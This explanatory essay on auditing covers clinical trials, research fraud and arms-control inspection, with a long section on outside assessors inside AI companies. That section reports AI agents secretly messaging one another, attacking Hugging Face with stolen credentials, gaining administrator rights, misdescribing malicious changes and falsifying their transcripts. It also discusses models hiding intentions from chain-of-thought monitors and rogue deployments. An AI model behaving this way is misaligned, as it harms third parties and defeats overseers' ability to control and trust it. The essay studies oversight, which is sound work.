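Companies that run trials do most of this checking themselves. They send monitors to each clinic to compare the trial database with the patients' charts. This catches typing errors, missing consent forms, ineligible patients and sometimes fraud. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1996* describes a study of a rare eye cancer in which investigators found more than 200 falsified items on the forms one person had submitted.

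Checking every item of data is slow. If a trial has 500 patients and 300 items for each, a monitor has 150,000 items to check. At one minute per item, that takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, not counting travel.

Most of that year of checking would do little good. If 1% of the blood pressure readings contain random typing errors, the averages will barely change. But one death that the clinic recorded as "left the study" could hide a fatal side effect. A monitor who checks only the ten most important items for each patient, such as consent, eligibility and the main result, needs about 83 hours. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, which regulators revised in 2025, companies should also concentrate on the data that matter most for patients' safety and the reliability of the results.

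Neither approach catches a doctor who invents a patient and writes a complete chart, because the database and the chart will agree. Companies can look for such cases by comparing clinics statistically. If blood pressure varies widely at 49 clinics and hardly at all at the fiftieth, someone should visit the fiftieth. But the Imanishi-Kari case is a reason to treat such a difference only as grounds for a visit, since the clinic may have unusual patients or measure blood pressure with a different machine.

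### When the records are missing

An auditor who finds no raw data should first report their absence as a finding. Without the data, the claim has less support than its author said, even if nobody did anything wrong.

Missing records justify less suspicion when honest people often lose records too. Suppose 20% of honest laboratories could not produce the raw data for a five-year-old paper, compared with 80% of dishonest ones. Missing data then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by four, which raises a 5% suspicion to about 17%. That is enough to justify further questions but not to end someone's career. A rule that requires laboratories to keep records makes a gap more informative, because honest laboratories will then lose fewer of them. In the Imanishi-Kari case, the rule for federal grants required researchers to keep data for only three years, and the HHS Departmental Appeals Board saw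 no basis for concluding that she had broken it.

The auditor can also check the laboratory's claims against records held by others. If a laboratory says it used 400 rats, the breeder should have invoices for about 400. A courier can say when a box of samples left the building, and payroll records show whether the technician who signed the notebook worked there at the time. An instrument's manufacturer may know when it serviced the machine and whether that model existed at the time of the experiment. International inspectors used a similar approach when they compared South Africa's nuclear declarations with its plants' old operating records, although those records came from the state itself.

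Outside sources don't always support the accuser. The Secret Service asked Western Union, which supplied the counter tape, and the company recalled that green tape had disappeared "around 1983 and 1984". This was too vague to help, because MIT could have gone on using old rolls. Representatives of Beckman, which made one of the counters, weakened the Secret Service's argument by saying that the printers often broke down and were easy to move between machines.

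The best option is often to test whatever physical material survives, as the investigators in Seoul did with Hwang's cells. If nothing survives, the claimant can repeat the experiment under supervision, as Obokata did, though even success would not prove that the original data were genuine.

### Records that agree because someone invented them

Auditors look for contradictions, so a forger who avoids them may pass. This is fairly easy if one person takes the readings, keeps the notebook and runs the computer. He can choose a result, work out readings that would produce it, and enter them over several weeks so that the dates look right. The audit trail will accurately show what he entered and when, but not that he made the readings up.

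Invented data are often too neat. An expert for the government made this point in the Imanishi-Kari hearing, and the panel partly relied on it when it decided that Imanishi-Kari's strange and conflicting results did not look fabricated. But a forger who knows this can also invent mishaps, such as spilled samples or a broken printer.

Records are harder to forge when some of them belong to outsiders who have no reason to help the forger. A researcher who invents 400 rats, for example, also needs a breeder willing to fake the invoices. But this protects only the steps in which outsiders took part. In Hwang's laboratory, a machine could measure real DNA and produce an authentic file that still supported a false claim, because someone had put the wrong label on a tube beforehand. An auditor could have checked every later step and found it correct. Discovering the substitution required her to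 take cells from the laboratory herself and have someone else test them, which was possible only because Hwang's team had kept some.

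## Outside assessors inside AI companies

An AI company keeps its training logs, internal test results and staff messages on its own computers, so an auditor can read them only with the company's permission. Since 2025 several companies have let outsiders read some of these records. Many have come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help. At first its staff mostly read what companies sent them. By late 2026 some were embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work in a company's offices with access to its internal systems.

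### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that their company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic had asked METR to examine the argument before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review worked.

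1. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team an uncut draft and showed which passages it planned to redact. It asked for comments on the argument and on the redactions.
2. Anthropic also shared an internal review by its own staff, samples of data from earlier tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. The two teams could talk in a shared channel on Slack, an office messaging service.
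3. METR sent an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that its assessment depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain its answer.
4. METR asked for more detail on five points and received replies in writing and in calls.
5. METR interviewed an employee to check the company's answers.
6. Both sides revised their documents. Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information and made no changes, and both documents came out on 28 October.

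The checklist covered things METR couldn't discover by using the model. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Several others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers read chains of thought for signs of bad intentions. But if the developer penalised the model during training for writing down bad intentions, it may have learned to leave them out.

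Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked its records, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR prompted this correction with a precise question, without inspecting any training files. But a company that wanted to hide the pressure could have repeated its first answer.

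METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not repeat them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence about a large company, especially if the person volunteered. METR had also asked Anthropic to make its answers available to employees, presumably so that anyone who spotted an error could object. An employee who has read the answers is less useful in an interview, so an assessor who wants both checks should do the interviews first.

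One of METR's five requests concerned the size of a training run. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It had raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues with an earlier version of the report, and it listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the final review. It also found the redactions small and reasonable. Anthropic had marked each redaction, so readers could see which passages were incomplete.

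METR said at the time that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its current practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The procedure can therefore help catch error and self-deception, as the correction about training pressure showed, but it offers little protection against fraud.

By November 2026 METR had listed four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The March 2026 review covered a report with five redactions, each with its own footnote, according to METR (2026). The report that METR reviewed in May had no redactions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal tests of how well AI does research. METR published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR (2026)),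 so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

### Four companies at once

The assessors chose which arguments to make in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, whereas a company makes that choice when it writes its own risk report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts could appear in the public report, and then wrote the public report.

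METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. They could not have made one that was hard to shut down. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing and running programs.)

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without any announcement. The companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering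 claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

The right to leave silently is probably the most serious of these limits. METR named four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. A company with alarming results has the strongest reason to withdraw, so those that remain may be safer than the industry as a whole. METR said it offered the option partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It could still have reported how many companies withdrew.

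### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside inspection of an AI company so far followed an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

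OpenAI let three researchers into its offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

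OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the investigators could not determine whether OpenAI could have prevented what the agents did.

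On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each a record of everything an agent wrote and did. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the attack, so the researchers couldn't use them to work out what share of the agents took no part in it. After the researchers pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. The researchers also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

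The researchers then tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If the true share is 95%, a sample of 100 will usually come within about four points of it. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the researchers could see only a bit more than 90% of what the agents had done on the board. The check would not have detected the removal of an agent's transcript if OpenAI had also removed that agent's messages. OpenAI said it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had.

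### Records that the agents had altered

In the earlier cases of fraud, the claimant had a motive to change the records. The agents under investigation at OpenAI had one too, because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR estimates that agents falsified parts of about 7% of the examined transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's automatic search missed several cases that the researchers knew about.

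METR also looked for signs that agents had deleted or edited messages on the board and saw no successful attempt. It could not rule this out, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of each day's messages, METR could have checked whether anyone changed them afterwards. In October METR argued that companies should treat the software that records their agents' actions as critical to security.

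The researchers could not read all this material themselves because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If the average was two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 65 years to read full-time. So the researchers had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis.

These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials and described its own malicious change to Hugging Face's files as harmless, and the analysis did not make clear that this description was deceptive.

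GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and it accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR did not catch it lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' motives, because a simple program can count messages but an analyst has to interpret motives. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read the transcripts.

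### What being there added

Almost everything the three visiting researchers established about the agents came from the transcripts and the message board. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but those staff had not watched 1,200 agents at work either, and OpenAI's understanding of the incident was still changing. If no transcripts had survived, the visitors could have reported only what OpenAI's staff believed had happened, and could not have counted the attackers or described how the agents reasoned.

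But the visits made the records much more useful. Staff explained how OpenAI had compiled the sets of transcripts, which the visitors needed to know to judge what was missing. After each of the first two visits, the visitors raised problems with the data, and OpenAI then provided more. The visitors probably also had to be on site to see unredacted transcripts, since a company is unlikely to send its most sensitive files to someone else's office.

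Staff sometimes had information that wasn't in the files. One researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with one another in some cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers on the board. The agreement did not allow the visitors to follow up on this useful lead.

Hugging Face, the investigators' one helpful source outside OpenAI, reported that it had cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts also showed agents losing access then. The investigators had only OpenAI's word for other facts. The company said it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July and that nothing critical to the incident had happened there in the ten days before. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July.

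They also couldn't run the main model to test whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. According to The Decoder, METR had asked in July for the ability to run such tests, along with complete transcripts and staff interviews, and had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR could always describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published text. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, whereas METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained the main model. METR says there were no unmarked redactions that were important to the conclusions. But it admits that the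 risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its decisions about wording and redactions, so its description of OpenAI may be somewhat tactful.

### From visitors to residents

During this investigation, OpenAI was also testing a longer arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers were not free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified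 this.

In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't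 veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR may still need some of what Anthropic withholds. METR's 2025 checklist included the assumption that the model doesn't do an especially large amount of hidden computation between one visible word and the next. An assessor who can't see the architecture probably has to take the company's word for this.

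METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside assessors. Assessors at the middle level can publish without the company's approval. Those at the lowest level receive less information, investigate a narrow topic and need approval to publish. One of these is SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report.

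OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR also plans a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor training runs.

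OpenAI chose the run that METR will examine, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company as saying METR would set its own priorities within it. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and reports from OpenAI's monitors. This should produce good evidence about that run, but none about misbehaviour in runs OpenAI did not select.

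Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. The table compares them with METR's at Anthropic and with those of the August investigation.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months |
| Access | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Roughly that of the company's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
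| Talking to employees | Nine researchers, on request | As with a colleague, except on restricted topics | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | One report, after OpenAI's redactions | No company veto | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except the scope and terms | Narrow categories set beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
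| What assessors may say about redactions | Whether important ones remain unmarked | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

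Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week in September. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it finds. If it has no access to the logs, or nobody kept any, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI confirms the story, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers learn that there is a question about monitoring but not what the engineer said.

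The rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken, repeat a rumour or hold a grudge, and a good auditor would look for a record anyway. Journalists check tips in a similar way, but a journalist with three independent witnesses can usually publish without the company's agreement. It isn't clear that Apollo could treat three employees' accounts as independent confirmation. If a decision left no record, the rule lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about it.

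The limits on whom Apollo may talk to could matter even more. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who fears for his job is unlikely to talk on those terms. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, which would avoid this problem.

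### The dispute over access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, who help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that none can read the company's internal Slack.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. When assessors learn something informally, they have a procedure for getting a statement from OpenAI about it.

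Von Arx is right that this is far less access than an employee has. Slack messages would be especially useful because staff write them at the time and for one another, not for an auditor. They also contain a great deal unrelated to safety. To limit what it reveals, OpenAI could let an assessor search only the channels of the teams whose work she is examining.

Three employees who had worked on safety also criticised OpenAI after it fired them, saying they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions. The published terms are better evidence, and they support Korbak's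 point that the assessors don't have employee-level access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, but welcomes the agreements because the four organisations are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily.

Even generous access is of limited use to a small team. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get teams of examiners and procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but six people can do useful work on a narrower question. Apollo's team will have about 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with at most 18 in the August investigation. The Geek's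 *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that the start date is not yet known, and that OpenAI can limit access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

Independence is harder to arrange than staffing, because the companies choose who assesses them. METR takes no payment for these assessments and can afford not to, since in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But it still needs the companies to invite it back. Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. That makes it look like contract work to Mowshowitz, who also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm.

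The companies have some good reason to be cautious. CNA reports that they worry about assessors taking secrets to rivals, and someone who has spent months inside one AI company would be a valuable recruit for another. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. These risks justify rules about devices and confidential details, but not a ban on saying what kind of information a company has redacted.

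### What the law requires

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and six technology companies signed the Accord in September 2026. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

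California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

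Courts can also make a company produce records. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR had agreed not to investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over its documents on the other incidents, including documents it has never shown to an assessor.

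## Inspection between states: what inspectors could and could not establish

A nuclear power's rivals can inspect it only if it agrees, because nobody can order it to hand over its files the way a judge can order an AI company to. It will want to limit what the inspectors see, since they may work for a country it could one day have to fight.

### From declarations to challenge inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. It combined several kinds of inspection.

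1. Each side declared how many banned missiles it had and where it kept them.
2. Inspectors made a baseline visit to the declared sites and compared what they found with the declaration.
3. They watched the other side destroy its missiles, and later confirmed that the sites had stopped working with them.
4. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.
5. At one factory in each country, they stayed permanently and monitored what came out.

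These visits mainly test whether a declaration is correct, not whether it is complete. A challenge inspection lets inspectors visit an undeclared site when another treaty member suspects a breach.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the accused state can't refuse a challenge inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop one. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can then keep them outside the suspected site for up to 108 hours. The inspectors can watch the exits for much of that time. The state would have time to burn papers or scrub a lab bench, but probably not to remove a production line unseen.

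Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. It can also make the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to inspect. If one building out of forty hides an illegal laboratory, inspectors who pick ten at random have a 25% chance of finding it. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it is hiding is innocent.

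No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The IAEA has also hardly ever used its similar right to "special inspections". Robert Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts two minor exceptions in about fifty years, in Romania and North Korea, and thinks the agency has in practice forfeited the right. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who inspected South Africa, Iraq and Libya for the agency. He says the agency prefers informal "transparency visits" because both sides can call them voluntary and they are less likely to cause a diplomatic row.

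### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a Soviet nuclear missile. The factory in the closed city of Votkinsk that had assembled SS-20s was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest differences were that the SS-25 had three stages instead of two, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

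From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory. They had the right to watch its exits day and night for 13 years and to patrol the perimeter, but they couldn't go in. They weighed and measured any railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. An imaging system, CargoScan, let them measure a missile inside its closed canister. Eight times a year they could pick a canister and have the cap opened to look inside.

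The openings alone would have been a modest check. If 80 missiles left in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10% chance of including it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of opening at least one would have been 67%. Together with the imaging, the openings were probably enough to deter cheating on any useful scale.

In March 1990 the two sides quarrelled over CargoScan, and a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile left the factory. Lifflander (2015) calls its departure a rare low point in the treaty's operation. FAS reports that the two sides agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns without reducing what the system could do under the treaty, and the inspectors had CargoScan working by the end of the month.

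The inspectors at Votkinsk could establish that no SS-20 was leaving through the gate. They couldn't tell what engineers were designing inside, or whether another factory was assembling SS-20s. For that, the treaty relied on other kinds of inspection, of which the American inspection agency made 452, according to FAS, and on spy satellites, which both countries promised not to interfere with. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

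The United States' right under the INF Treaty to monitor the gate of Russia's Votkinsk missile plant expired in 2001. It raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to NTI. Its main complaint was about a new cruise missile, which inspectors at Votkinsk could have detected only if Russia had assembled it there.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

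An image of a missile can reveal more than the inspectors need to know. The problem is worse with nuclear warheads. If a country promises to dismantle 100 of them, inspectors have to make sure it doesn't dismantle dummies instead. But the measurements that would identify a real warhead could also show how to build one.

One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the object, compares the result with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such machines between 1996 and 2002. Robert Kelley reports that the partners declared the project a success but never used the machines. They feared that design secrets would leak to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons. Each side also has reason to distrust a machine built by the other, since the host could rig it to show green for anything and the inspectors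 could make it secretly store what it measures.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid taking the secret measurement. The method starts with a warhead that the inspectors have good reason to think is real, for instance because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host shines a beam of neutrons through this reference warhead and through the one to be dismantled, and detectors behind each object count the neutrons that arrive.

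Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead will bring the total to an agreed number. Suppose the agreed number is 5,000 and a real warhead lets 3,200 neutrons through to one detector. The host loads that detector with 1,800. After the test, every detector reads about 5,000, so the readings give the inspectors no information about the design. If the object is a dummy that lets 3,500 neutrons through to that detector, it reads about 5,300. A count of 5,000 typically varies by about 70, so an excess of 300 is hard to explain as chance.

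A dishonest host could load the dummy's detector with 1,500 instead. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set goes with which object. If the sets differ, the inspectors have an even chance of pairing them the wrong way round, which would give readings of 4,700 and 5,300. After ten such tests, with new detectors and a new choice each time, a dishonest host would escape detection about once in 1,024 attempts.

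The 2014 paper supported this with calculations for a test object. In 2016, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used a similar system in a laboratory to tell apart arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

Comparing an object with a reference warhead shows only that the two match. If the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass, so the inspectors need to know where the reference came from. The comparison also can't detect warheads that the state never presented.

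### South Africa after the bombs were gone

South Africa built seven nuclear devices and had secretly dismantled them by 1991. It then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, without saying what it was for. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs, and his government invited the IAEA to visit the places where they had been made. By then the government had destroyed most of its records of the weapons.

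*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how inspectors examined the surviving operating and accounting records from the time and measured the uranium itself.

The comparison works because all the natural uranium that enters an enrichment plant must end up in either the enriched product or the depleted waste, called tails. About 0.71% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. To make one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium and leave 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, a plant needs about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. A plant that recorded processing 100 tonnes this way should therefore have made about 458 kilograms of product. If inspectors test the tails and find only 0.25% uranium-235, the plant must have extracted more than it recorded, enough for about 514 kilograms of product. The missing 55 kilograms or so would be enough for at least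 one bomb.

The claimant supplied the records, but inspectors could check them against samples of the waste. A forger would therefore have to make years of daily records agree with one another and with the waste. The checking was slow because some of the uranium was stuck in filters or mixed into drums of rubbish. Robert Kelley says that inspectors spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium and that measuring some of the waste took until 2012.

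Checking South Africa's account of its bombs took about 30 person-days. Kelley was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff who had clearance for the work, and he had to rely on visits, interviews and the remaining equipment. He reports that everything South Africa declared about its weapons work was true "as far as could be determined". The inspectors agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers or the military systems that might have delivered the bombs. Kelley considered these limits reasonable, and they didn't prevent him from reaching a conclusion.

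Nobody could have proved that every drawing of the bombs was gone. But a hidden drawing is of little use without enriched uranium, so South Africa's destruction of its weapons records mattered less than it might have. The country was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium because inspectors could continue to measure it.

According to Kelley, the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day inspections in the late 1990s, and when some turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. Most people who want to know how the inspectors reached their conclusions now depend on summaries and the memories of surviving inspectors.

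### Iraq: powerful inspectors and hidden programmes

Inspectors had far more power in Iraq after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council forced it to accept inspections anywhere and at any time, with access to any person or document. Robert Kelley gives one example of what ordinary inspections had missed. The IAEA did not know that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing large amounts of refined uranium ore, although American intelligence did, and aircraft bombed the plant on the third night of the air campaign.

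Iraq at first denied that it was enriching uranium. In June 1991 inspectors acting on intelligence photographed trucks carrying parts of enormous magnets out of a military site, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The magnets belonged to electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium by an old and wasteful method that few experts had expected. Dust from buildings and equipment also contained uranium that didn't fit Iraq's account. In July Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme but said it was peaceful.

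Documents contradicted that. In September a team searched a building in Baghdad and found papers on the design of a bomb. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards kept the team in a car park for four days.

The biological programme stayed hidden longer. Inspectors repeatedly visited the Al Hakam plant, which Iraq said made animal feed, and couldn't prove otherwise. They made progress when foreign suppliers provided sales records, which showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium (the broth in which bacteria multiply), far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it denied putting them into weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and took inspectors to a farm where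 they found crates of documents.

Iraq also shows that destroying evidence can leave a state unable to prove a true claim later. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present or adequate records, and years later it couldn't prove how many it had destroyed. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analyzed.

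By 2003 Iraq was cooperating, and Kelley says the IAEA's large, experienced team thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme was left. This is about as close as inspectors have come to proving that a programme doesn't exist, and it took unlimited access, suppliers' records and more than a decade of work. Their findings still didn't persuade the governments that invaded Iraq that year.

### The Soviet biological laboratories

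In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had signed a convention that banned such weapons. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who allowed their experts to visit. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in a chapter of *Verification Yearbook 2002* (Kelly 2002).

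The two sides negotiated over the number of sites, the length of the visits and even the vaccinations, which gave the laboratories time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes.

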